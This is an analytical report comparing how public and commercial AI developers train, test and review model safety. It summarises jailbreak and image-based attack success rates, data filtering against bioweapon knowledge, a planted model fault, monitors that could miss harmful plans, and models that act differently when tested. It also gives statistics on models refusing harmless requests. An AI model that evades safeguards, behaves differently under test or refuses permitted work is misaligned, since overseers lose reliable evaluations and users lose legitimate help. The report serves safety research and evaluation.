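Ai2 depends more on public data and benchmarks. Olmo 3's post-training begins with 2.1 million examples to imitate, followed by 150,000 pairs of better and worse answers, according to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reused most of the procedure. One of the safety datasets, CoCoNot, teaches a model when not to comply and supplies 10,957 of the examples and 2,203 of the pairs. Ai2 has also built WildGuard, an open classifier that other developers can use to judge whether a prompt or an answer is harmful.

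While training Olmo 3, Ai2 tracked the model's results on six sets of safety tests. Its technical report names the tests and gives the rules for scoring them. Some of the tests penalise excessive caution. On WildJailbreak, for instance, half the score comes from refusing harmful prompts and half from answering harmless ones, so a model that refused everything would get 50%.

Ai2 tracked HarmBench, among other tests, during development, whereas the Swiss team held it back. Olmo's better result on HarmBench could therefore be partly due to Ai2's use of the test during development. The two teams also treat scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, differently. Ai2 counts every wrong answer as a gain in safety, so a model can look safer just by knowing less chemistry. Xu and colleagues report the score without saying which direction is better.

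Ai2's approach is easy to repeat, because anyone can download the model, the data and the tests. But public benchmarks consist of requests that somebody has already thought of. Determined testers, or tests on a copy of the model with its refusals removed, are more likely to show what a criminal could do with the model after some work.

### Thresholds at commercial labs

Commercial labs organise much of their testing around capability thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a fairly typical example, covers three abilities: helping with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and improving AI itself. A model rated "High" could make existing routes to severe harm easier, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model rated "Critical" could open up new routes, and OpenAI needs safeguards while developing it. OpenAI defines severe harm as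 thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

A company that hosts its models can meet these conditions partly by monitoring their use. If an open-weight model crossed a similar threshold, its developer would have to remove the dangerous ability or keep the weights private.

Through its framework, OpenAI tells outsiders in advance roughly what should stop a release, which the Swiss Apertus team doesn't do. But OpenAI still decides for itself whether a model has reached a threshold. It also reserves the right to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The Apertus team similarly compares its model with what is already available, but OpenAI's models are much more capable.

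METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release. METR gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, many related to AI research. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. It also misread some subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success on a more open-ended research task.

METR couldn't find the upper limit of Mythos 5's ability because it had too few sufficiently difficult tasks. It instead relied on the general trend in AI progress and a small amount of information from Anthropic, and concluded that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

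This was easier for the Swiss testers, who could read a recipe and see that it was incomplete. When a model passes nearly every test, the evaluators learn mainly that they need harder tests, which someone has to build before the next model arrives.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A model can do harm while only the company's staff are using it, and the danger depends partly on how well the company monitors it. Models may also notice they are being tested and behave differently. Apollo wants to be an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But the attack on Hugging Face supports its case, since no check of a finished model could have caught it.

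The companies have given outside reviewers more access in stages. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR has also reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

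In October, Anthropic went further and gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish all safety-relevant information because some of it would help criminals or competitors. It would rather show this material to experts who own no shares in the company and let them publish their conclusions. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions.

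The first results suggest that the right to redact matters a great deal. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose the redactions and list, in general terms, what it couldn't discuss. But much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't judge whether METR chose the right one.

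By contrast, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was done under the older terms, and Anthropic cut nothing, although it could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. This is probably because the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and evaluators with less access see fewer secrets that a company might want to remove. A company's formal right to edit or block a review is therefore a poor guide to how much the public will learn, and it is more useful to ask what each published report left out.

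OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements for four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. A delay could matter as much as a redaction if it held back a critical report until after a model's release.

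EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Olmo does well on repeatability. Anthropic does badly because outsiders can't rerun an assessment based on secret evidence. Apertus is in between, because anyone can remove the refusals from a copy of the model and test it, but they would have to write their own questions.

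### Too few testers or too little to test

The credits for Apertus 1.5 list about 130 contributors, eleven of them under evaluations and safety. At least three of the eleven also helped train the models. METR alone has six people at Anthropic, in addition to the company's own safety staff. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to publish a comparable breakdown of its staff.

Computing power is probably less of an obstacle than finding people who can design a good test or spot a faulty tokenizer setting before the release date. The charter stage needed only 256 GPU hours, while Ai2 used about 113,000 (21 days on 224 chips) to extend the reasoning training for Olmo 3.1. The models and chips differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a public developer has enough computing power for many more rounds of safety training than it runs.

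Several gaps in the Swiss process come from this shortage: the unfinished companion test, the unreported work on self-harm, the images that nobody screened again, and the hundreds of languages without manual tests. A larger budget for staff would reduce all of them.

Other gaps in testing exist because Apertus is a weak model. The Swiss team has little reason to test whether the model could automate weeks of AI research or sabotage its developers' computers, and paying for those tests now would leave less money for more useful ones.

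The Apertus team had planned to include tool use in reinforcement learning, but left it out because the servers that ran the tools were too slow. This made Apertus a weak agent, and the team tested it only on single exchanges with tools, not on long tasks. A shortage of resources had lowered the model's ability, which made further tests seem unnecessary. But anyone who downloads Apertus can add the missing training. The team already removes refusals from copies of the model to see what a criminal could do with it, and it could also train a copy to use tools before the next release.

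The biggest gap at commercial labs is the lack of public evidence, more because of competition than money. The labs have the staff to produce the evidence but don't want rivals to see it.

| Step | Apertus 1.5 | Olmo 3 | Anthropic and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Filters text for toxicity and personal details, relies on others for images and audio | Publishes the data for anyone to check | Filter their own data, which outsiders can't inspect |
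| Refusal training | About 16,000 examples, plus charter training for the smaller model | Public safety datasets, including CoCoNot | Extensive, but with undisclosed examples |
| Hazard tests | Benchmarks, then manual tests on copies without refusals | Public benchmarks | Tests against capability thresholds |
| Agent tests | Single exchanges with tools only | None among the six safety test sets used in development | Long software and research tasks |
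| Outside review | One security company and two defence bodies before release | Anyone, after release | Embedded evaluators, subject to redactions |
| Published criteria | Charter and benchmarks, but not the criteria for manual tests | Benchmarks and scoring rules | Thresholds, but only part of the evidence |

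## Safety research by universities, nonprofits and governments

Non-commercial bodies also do safety research that has little to do with releasing their own models. They write tests, look for ways around safeguards, study how models work inside and develop training methods that any company can copy. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) collected safety papers partly from a list of 35 labs, which includes Google, Meta and Anthropic as well as nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR, university groups such as Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Companies also use some of this work. According to Tan and colleagues, EleutherAI's evaluation harness, a program that runs standard tests on language models, has become a de facto industry standard.

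Commercial models are harder to study because researchers usually depend on the company. An outsider can send prompts to Claude or ChatGPT and read the answers, but can't alter the training, look inside the model or see how other people use it. Companies sometimes give researchers free credits, but may monitor what the researchers do with them. OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' output to develop competing models, and Tan and colleagues warn that rules like this can limit adversarial testing and attempts to reproduce results.

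Open weights remove many of these obstacles. Google, for example, has published Gemma Scope, a set of tools that split the internal activity of its open-weight Gemma models into patterns that people can interpret. François and colleagues think such releases could benefit safety research significantly. But researchers can't determine from the weights whether a model would have been safer if it had never been trained on certain documents.

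### Filtering out dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) at EleutherAI, UK AISI and Oxford University trained models from scratch. They wanted a safeguard that would survive tampering with an open-weight model.

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. One model trained on unfiltered text. For the others, the team removed documents that might teach biology relevant to weapons. A Llama model compiled a list of technical terms from about 24,000 biology documents, and a program flagged any training document that contained at least two of those terms. It flagged about 8% of the documents. The stricter filter removed all of them. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the last 50 billion tokens and kept the ones that seemed harmless. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing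 used to train the model.

The team compared the filtered models with the unfiltered model and with copies of it that used circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful text. It measured hazardous knowledge with biology questions from WMDP, which the Swiss and Olmo teams also use. Always picking the longest of the four answers gave a score of 46%, so the team had to clean up the questions first. In a harder version, where the model rated each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. Circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on multiple-choice questions. Filtering caused no noticeable loss of general ability on tests of common sense, reading and 53 subjects outside biology.

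The team then tried to undo the safeguards by training the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filters had removed. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps of such training, but the filtered models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps, when the attack ended. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the protection from filtering. That result is especially useful for national-language projects, which can accidentally damage a model's safeguards this way.

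The 10,000-step attack was small in absolute terms, taking about 17 hours on two chips and costing less than $100 at $2 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues expect the attacker's main difficulty to be finding good training text, since creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. They haven't tested this expectation.

The filtered models could still answer hazardous questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, and an agent with web search might find such passages by itself. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attack that used both further training and a supplied passage. Filtering seems to do little against habits such as abusive language, which don't depend on precise facts. The models were small, handled only text and had no ordinary post-training, so it isn't clear how well filtering would work on a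 leading model.

This experiment requires control over pretraining, because the models must differ in their training data and as little else as possible. Even unlimited access to a company's finished model would not be enough. By the EU's formula, training each model took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations, less than 0.4% of the total for the first Apertus 70B. If the chips ran as efficiently as those used for Apertus, that would be about 21,000 GPU hours, or $43,000 per model at $2 an hour. Many universities could afford this, though EleutherAI relied on donated chips to develop the filters, and the team ran its attacks on Isambard, a British public supercomputer.

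Several companies had already said that they filtered dangerous material from their pretraining data, but none had published precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked. Anthropic reported a filtering experiment later the same month. Kyle O'Brien also worked on *Alignment Pretraining*, which used models of the same size to test whether training on text about AI affects how a model behaves. Adding text about well-behaved AI systems reduced the models' misalignment score from 45% to 9%. But the Apertus team still lists no filter for hazardous science.

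EleutherAI is committed to openness and released the models and code from the biology study, but it decided that the documents it had filtered out were better kept private.

### What companies and universities study

The most direct comparison of company and university safety research is by Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used an OpenAI model to help pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight subjects. They split credit for each paper among institutions in proportion to their shares of its authors. Separate keyword searches covered particular risks and uses.

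| | Six universities | Five companies |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI papers, adjusted for authorship | 3,578 | 1,527 |
| Citations per paper | 22 | 78 |
| Share on safety and reliability | 12% | 16% |
| Papers on medical uses | 53 | 9 |
| Papers on misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Papers on factual and coding errors | 28 | 24 |
| Papers on persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety work than any of the universities. The companies concentrated on alignment (training models to behave as intended) and on testing, while universities produced most of the influential work on ethics and bias. Even after accounting for subject matter, a company paper had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the most cited 1%.

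Strauss and colleagues found that only 4% of the companies' papers concern the high-risk areas in the keyword search, and conclude that companies severely neglect the risks of AI in everyday use. But the universities' share was only 6%, and they published proportionally less than the companies about factual and coding errors. The sample also misses an OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations, which would have increased the companies' lead. It leaves out nonprofits and government institutes, so it can't show what non-commercial researchers as a whole contribute.

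Counting papers also misses safety research that companies don't publish. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), which sorted 80 company papers by subject, notes that a company may leave such work unpublished to protect a commercial advantage or because nobody wants to write the paper.

Universities often fail to study harms that companies would rather ignore. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched papers from leading AI conferences and technical documents for seven companies' models for mentions of various harms. They found little about addiction or the loss of human skills in either. Of about 18,000 conference papers in 2025, ten dealt with threats to thinking or mental health. Chalkidis and Søgaard suspect that industry has captured the academic agenda, partly through its money and computing power. Another explanation they give is that these harms are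 hard to measure and academics need to publish often.

Safety research as a whole is similarly biased towards what researchers can measure on a model. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, examined 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found that safety research grew from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Of the safety papers, 94% relied on automated measurements and only 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly. Silva and Oduro don't separate companies from universities, so these figures can't show which is responsible for the bias.

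Academic work is also not always easier to check. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that since 2018, papers with company authors have documented more of the details needed to repeat an experiment than other papers. Companies tend to cite each other, but *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) puts the difference at only 2%.

Lack of data is a more serious obstacle for universities. They can study medical advice or persuasion with volunteers, but companies hold records of how models behave in millions of real conversations. Strauss and colleagues propose giving approved academics limited samples, accredited auditors fuller access under confidentiality agreements, and regulators the power to demand records. Companies would need some legal protection, since these records could be used as evidence against them in court.

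### Government testers

Governments can sometimes get access that universities can't. Britain set up UK AISI in 2023, and the United States created a similar body, which it renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Both employ people who can test other developers' models, rather than trying to build a rival to ChatGPT. This lets a government work on AI safety for far less than it would cost to train a leading model.

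In 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The American testers found that publicly known jailbreaks got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. Government testers can also consult weapons experts and use classified information, which few universities could do.

This testing depended on voluntary agreements. An institute that needs a company's cooperation for the next model may hesitate to publish harsh findings about the current one. The European Commission is in a stronger position because it can test models without a company's consent, though it still needs enough skilled testers.

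Researchers can test open-weight models without the developer's cooperation. In 2025 CAISI tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and reported that, with a common jailbreak, the most resistant one complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. CAISI is part of the US government, which also wanted American AI to win customers from China, so it was hardly a neutral judge. But other researchers can download DeepSeek's models and repeat that part of the test.

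A testing institute can find out what a model does more easily than why. A country can test commercial models without building its own, but to learn why models behave as they do, its researchers will still need some models whose training they control, even if these are small. For *Deep Ignorance*, for example, UK AISI needed a partner that could pretrain models.

### Small copies of leading models

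*Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to give outsiders a closer substitute for commercial models. Within one to three months of releasing a leading model, a lab would have to publish the weights of a small analogue. The analogue would have between 0.5% and 5% as many parameters, train on the same data and learn partly by imitating the larger model. Researchers could develop safety methods on it, and the lab could then apply them to the original.

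The proposal depends on those methods working at both sizes. In one experiment, researchers found a pattern of internal activity that suppressed a deliberately planted fault in a model with half a billion parameters. They then transferred the pattern to models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. It reduced the fault's frequency from nearly 100% to less than 5%. Another study transferred similar patterns from models with 1 or 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion.

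These results are encouraging, but the larger model was at most eight times the size of the smaller one, while under the proposal the original would be 20 to 200 times as large as its analogue. Upadhyay and colleagues admit that some behaviour may appear only in the largest models. Agents that coordinate an attack or notice that they are being tested are probably the hardest to study this way. All four researchers also work for the same company, Martian, and one led the first of the transfer experiments.

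The proposal's cost estimate of $92,759 for an analogue with 8 billion parameters also looks much too low. It allows 5,700 GPU hours for the main training, but the additional pretraining of Apertus 1.5, a model of the same size, took about 225,000. At the proposal's price of about $12 an hour, that would cost $2.8 million, which a leading lab could still easily afford.

Secrecy and misuse are bigger obstacles than cost. Competitors could learn from an analogue how a lab trains its models, and anyone could remove the analogue's refusals. The proposal is meant to limit both problems by keeping the analogue small, delaying its release and requiring a security evaluation first. The lab could also describe its training data only in general terms, so outsiders couldn't repeat the biology experiment with the lab's data.

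The idea seems worth trying for research on refusals, bias and models' internal workings, because thousands of researchers could use an analogue, while only a few evaluators can work inside a lab. Testing an analogue would be a poor replacement for testing the full model, though, and regulators could weaken oversight by accepting it as one.

### LawZero

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks researchers should also build a different kind of AI. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, with $30 million from donors including the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, according to Fortune (2025).

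Leading labs mostly build agents, which pursue goals. Bengio wants to build a "Scientist AI" that has no goals and only tries to explain what it observes and predict what will happen. In a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he proposed using it to monitor agents. Before an agent could run a command on a hospital's computers, for example, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of serious harm. A separate program would block the command if the estimate exceeded a fixed limit, such as one in 10,000. A system without goals shouldn't let a harmful command through to advance a goal of its own, as a monitoring agent might. Fortune (2026) reports that Bengio also thinks such a system could speed up scientific discovery and provide a trustworthy base for more capable AI.

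Critics doubt that the approach would be as sound in practice. They also worry that it will arrive too late, because leading models are improving quickly and are expensive to match, according to the introduction to *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, an interview from April 2026. One difficulty is that a good predictor is easy to turn into an agent, because someone could keep asking it which action would best achieve a goal and have a program carry out each answer. A monitor that understands much less than the agent could also miss a harmful plan, so LawZero may have to keep up with the leading labs in at least some subjects.

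LawZero's clearest progress so far is in fundraising. In October 2026 Bengio wrote that Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to its work that month and that he had a plan to raise billions more. This would make LawZero mainly state-funded, and so a public developer. $200 million is a lot for a nonprofit, but OpenAI spent about that much on computing every ten days in 2024.

### Whether safety researchers should leave

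Bengio made that announcement in his open letter of 8 October, which urged people who prioritise safety to leave the leading labs. He argued that their work there wasn't slowing a dangerous race enough, and that it sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to release. The letter was also partly a recruitment appeal, as he said that LawZero and similar groups needed more people.

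The usual reply is that someone has to do safety work where the most capable models are. Bengio partly agrees, acknowledging that insiders have "vastly more information and resources" than the public. People who stay can also speak out. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, important staff who remained publicly endorsed his warning (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

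Coxon gave Time a less hopeful reason for staying. Many colleagues, he said, had accepted the race as inevitable and were just trying to make their own work as safe as possible. If he is right, some of them may be doing useful work on individual models without affecting the decisions that worry them most.

Joe Benton left Anthropic for METR, where he could continue working on commercial models. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he explained that he was moving because competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety. METR's evaluators inside Anthropic can see some of what employees see without depending on the company for their pay, but there are only a few such positions.

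The best choice probably depends on the job. Someone who monitors a lab's internal agents can't do that from a university, and if they leave, the lab might replace them with someone less careful. A researcher who studies data filtering on small models could do much the same work at EleutherAI and publish all of it. Bengio's advice is much stronger for the researcher, provided a nonprofit can pay for the chips.

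## Whether non-commercial models are safer

A nonprofit can do excellent safety research and still release a model with weak safeguards, so finding out whose models are safer requires testing them. Researchers have published many such tests, but almost none separates the effect of ownership from the other differences between universities and companies.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison would use models that differ only in ownership. They would be of similar size and age and share a base model. Testers would use the same prompts, languages, settings and judge, usually another AI model that decides whether each answer is harmful.

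Testers would also have to count refusals of harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would otherwise look perfectly safe. They would have to test hosted and downloadable models under the same conditions, since a company's hosted model may have filters around it, while testers usually run Apertus or Olmo without any.

No published study seems to meet all these conditions. Researchers can't randomly assign owners to AI developers, and there are few non-commercial developers to study. Testing two versions of Apertus does little to enlarge the sample, because the same team made both.

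Whether a safety comparison should match developers by budget depends on the question. A hospital choosing a model today wants to know how each one behaves as released, whatever the developer's budget. Matching would hide part of the answer, because ownership affects safety partly through funding. A government deciding whether to fund a public developer wants to know what that developer would do with an adequate budget. In that case, a comparison without matching would confuse the effects of public ownership with those of a small budget.

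The move of Olmo's core team from Ai2 to Microsoft could eventually help test whether non-commercial models are safer, because the same people will have built models for both kinds of owner. The test would be only partial, because they will also have far more computing power at Microsoft.

### The Seoul study of sovereign models

Chae and colleagues at Seoul National University wrote ten harmful requests, two on each of five subjects, and reworded each in 75 ways meant to get past a model's refusals, which gave 750 outputs for each of nine models. Their results seem at first to be evidence against non-commercial developers.

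| Model | Developer | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Meta | 14.5% |
| Llama3-8B | Meta | 15.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | Alibaba | 32.3% |
| Typhoon (built on Llama3-8B) | SCBX, a Thai financial group | 34.0% |
| Exaone3-7.8B | LG | 36.5% |
| Mistral-123B | Mistral | 56.8% |
| Qwen2-72B | Alibaba | 61.5% |
| Nordic model (built on Llama3-8B) | AI Sweden | 70.8% |
| Ministral-8B | Mistral | 73.6% |

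Among the smaller models, Llama3-8B failed in 15.6% of cases, and those from domestic developers failed in 32.3% to 73.6%. Typhoon failed about twice as often as the Llama model it was built on, and the Nordic model more than four times as often. The Nordic model also answered five of the ten requests when they were undisguised, while Llama3-8B answered none. These results fit the earlier finding that further training can weaken safeguards by accident.

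But AI Sweden is the only developer in the table that isn't a company, so the study tests the effect of a model being local much more than the effect of who owns it. Chae and colleagues attribute the higher rates to smaller companies with limited global reach, but in their results that group includes Alibaba, one of the world's largest technology companies. The lowest and highest domestic rates, Alibaba's 32.3% and Mistral's 73.6%, both come from commercial developers. Model size doesn't explain the pattern either, since Alibaba's larger model did much worse than its smaller one.

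The models date from 2024, and Chae and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one family of attacks. The 750 outputs come from ten requests, so a model that always complied with one of them would gain ten percentage points from that request alone. The difference between Typhoon and Exaone is therefore too small to be meaningful, but one or two unusual requests can't explain the 55-point gap between Llama3-8B and the Nordic model.

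Typhoon and the Nordic model allow a nearly fair comparison of owners, because they have the same base and size and were tested on the same requests. The company's model failed in 34.0% of cases and the research centre's in 70.8%. A single pair can't show that ownership caused the difference, because the two teams also used different data for different languages. But a funder could repeat the comparison with a dozen national models built on the same base, half by companies and half by public bodies. This would cost little, since the models already exist or would be built anyway.

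### Two non-commercial developers against four companies

The best direct comparison so far is *How I Aligned Your Model*, a study from ETH Zurich. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) produced versions of 200 harmful English requests from HarmBench in 60 languages. Some were close translations, and others replaced foreign details with local ones, such as an extremist group from the country concerned. They also wrote harmless requests with nearly the same wording, and tested the models on both kinds with and without jailbreaks. An open-weight OpenAI model judged every answer.

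| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, translated | Harmful, jailbreak | Harmless but refused | Harmless but refused, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B (Alibaba) | 0.5% | 0.4% | Under 0.1% | 3.5% | 31.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B (OpenAI) | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 31.8% | 56.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 6.5% | 4.2% | 2.0% | 3.2% | 13.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 13.0% | 5.3% | 10.3% | 7.7% | 26.6% |
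| Olmo 3.1 32B (Ai2) | 0.0% | 13.7% | 16.6% | 4.6% | 16.8% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.0% | 1.9% | 24.6% | 25.1% | 8.7% |
| Apertus 1.0 70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 30.9% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| Apertus 1.0 8B | 8.5% | 10.1% | 31.8% | 10.2% | 5.3% |

The non-commercial models Olmo 3.1 and Apertus 1.5 complied with none of the plain requests in English, while Gemma complied with 6.5% and Llama with 13.0%. Anyone who tested only in English might conclude that the non-commercial models were safer.

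Translation changes the models' ranking. Olmo's failure rate rose from zero to 13.7%, the highest in the table, probably because Ai2 trains it mainly on English. Apertus 1.5 failed in 1.9% of cases, less often than Gemma or Llama.

The clearest difference between commercial and non-commercial models is on jailbreaks, where each of the four non-commercial models failed more often than any of the four commercial ones. This is limited evidence that ownership matters, because the four non-commercial models come from only two developers. If the six developers were ranked at random, those two would take the bottom two places one time in 15.

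Excess caution explains part of the gap. When Neuwinger and colleagues put harmless requests inside jailbreaks, OpenAI's model refused 56% of them and Alibaba's refused 31%, so both models seem to react partly to the jailbreak itself. But caution can't explain the whole gap, because Gemma, which is almost the same size as Olmo, gave fewer harmful answers in the jailbreak test and also refused fewer harmless requests. Google seems to have done this part of the safety work better.

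The refusal rates for harmless requests are probably overstated. Human experts agreed with 91% of the labels on harmful requests but only 65% of those on harmless ones, often because a request labelled harmless looked dangerous to them. All three researchers also worked on Apertus, which would be a bigger concern if Apertus had done well against jailbreaks.

The table also includes two generations of the same public model. Between September 2025 and July 2026, the smaller Apertus model's failure rate on translated requests fell from 10.1% to 1.9%, while its refusal rate on harmless ones rose from 10.2% to 25.1%. A new round of post-training under the same owner moved the translated score by about as much as the gap between Apertus 1.0 and Google's or Meta's models.

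### Apertus 1.5 on text and images

Xu and colleagues tested the Apertus 1.5 models on a wider range of harms, with mixed results. The smaller model's HarmBench figure of 26.5%, cited earlier, mostly measures jailbreaks, which count about five times as much as plain requests. The larger model did no better, at 29.1%, but both improved on their predecessors (35.2% and 31.9%).

Apertus did much better on social bias. Its 70-billion-parameter version scored 80.5% on BBQ, the best of the seven models, against 75.3% for Qwen3.5 9B, 73.2% for Olmo 3 7B and 72.0% for Llama 3.3 70B. It scored 86.8% on recognising hateful statements, close to Llama's 87.3%. But the update made both sizes worse on a test of toxic text in several languages. The smaller model's rate of toxic text rose from 4.7% to 7.9% and the larger one's from 3.7% to 7.0%, while Qwen's was 3.9%.

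Post-training also made both models far more cautious. From the imitation stage to the end of post-training, the share of borderline OR-Bench requests they refused rose from 3.6% to 81.5% for the smaller model and from 2.9% to 67.6% for the larger one. Xu and colleagues report no OR-Bench scores for other developers' models, so the ETH Zurich comparison is a better guide to how unusual this is. In that comparison, Apertus 1.5 refused about seven times as many harmless requests as Qwen, but fewer than OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

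They also ran MM-SafetyBench, which tests whether adding an image to a harmful request gets past a model's refusals. It covers more non-commercial developers than any other test here. The score is the share of attempts that failed, so higher is safer.

| Model | Developer | Non-commercial? | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | Google | No | 82.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Alibaba | No | 78.0% |
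| Molmo2 8B | Ai2 | Yes | 74.9% |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | Swiss AI Initiative | Yes | 71.5% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Swiss AI Initiative | Yes | 62.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Alibaba | No | 57.6% |
| EuroVLM 9B | EU-funded universities and companies | Mostly | 47.9% |
| Pixtral 12B | Mistral | No | 42.1% |
| Emu3 8B | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Yes | 33.9% |

The two groups' scores overlap almost completely. Without the larger Apertus, which is many times the size of the others, the four company models average 64.9% and the four non-commercial models 54.7%. The company model is safer in 11 of the 16 possible pairings of a company model with a non-commercial one. If the models were labelled at random, companies would win at least 11 pairings about a quarter of the time, so the result is weak evidence that company models are safer.

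A model's age seems to matter more than who owns it. Pixtral, from a company, and Emu3, from a public institute, have the lowest scores, and both came out in 2024. Alibaba's score rose by 20 points from Qwen2.5-VL to Qwen3-VL. Comparing this year's company models with last year's public ones could easily make progress across the field look like an effect of ownership.

### When a model is too weak to fail

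A low attack success rate can also mean that a model didn't understand the request. In *XL-SafetyBench*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) counted irrelevant or incoherent replies separately from real refusals. They wrote 450 jailbreaks for each of ten countries, based on local harms such as fraud involving South Korea's large housing deposits, and had native speakers check the material. They then tested 10 leading models and 27 local ones.

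Among the local models, those with fewer successful attacks tended to give more irrelevant or incoherent replies (a correlation of −0.81). Some negative correlation is inevitable, because every reply is classed as a success, a refusal or a failure to engage. But if good safeguards had explained the low attack success rates, most of the difference would have been made up of real refusals. Choi and colleagues conclude that several local models had low rates because they failed to engage with the request.

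The leading models also did poorly on this test, despite far more spending on their safety. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in 43.4% of cases and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 47.1%.

*IndicSafeEval* (Mondal, Mamta and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in India. The researchers rewrote 300 harmful questions in six persuasive styles and translated them into Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi, making 7,200 prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B failed in 77.7% of cases, Google's Gemma 3 4B in 73.9%, the local firm Sarvam's Sarvam-M in 70.3%, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B in 69.1%. The lowest rate by far was 38.9%, for Nanda, a Hindi model built on Llama by the Abu Dhabi university MBZUAI and corporate partners.

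Nanda's low average failure rate overstates its public developer's success. Nanda failed in 68.3% of cases in Hindi, almost the same rate as Sarvam-M. Its average is low because it failed in only 26.1% of cases in Bengali and 23.2% in Punjabi, languages in which it had little training. Some of its caution in those two languages may be real, since the judge counted more than half of its answers there as explicit refusals. But those refusals offer little protection to the Hindi speakers the model was made for.

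Sarvam-M has three to six times as many parameters as most of the other models in the study, and the study didn't include the Mistral model it was built on. The results therefore can't show whether Sarvam made the model's safeguards better or worse. The rates of harmful answers are probably a little too high for every model, because the AI judge rated 73% of a sample of answers as harmful, while human reviewers rated 67% as harmful.

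### Differences among companies

Commercial models vary so much in safety that the label "commercial" is nearly useless for judging how safe a model is. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao et al., 2026) tested 18 models, all from companies, with five kinds of jailbreak. The jailbreaks succeeded least often against Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.07% of attempts) and most often against DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (45.33%). These rates imply about 1,500 attempts per model, with one success against the Claude model and about 680 against the DeepSeek model.

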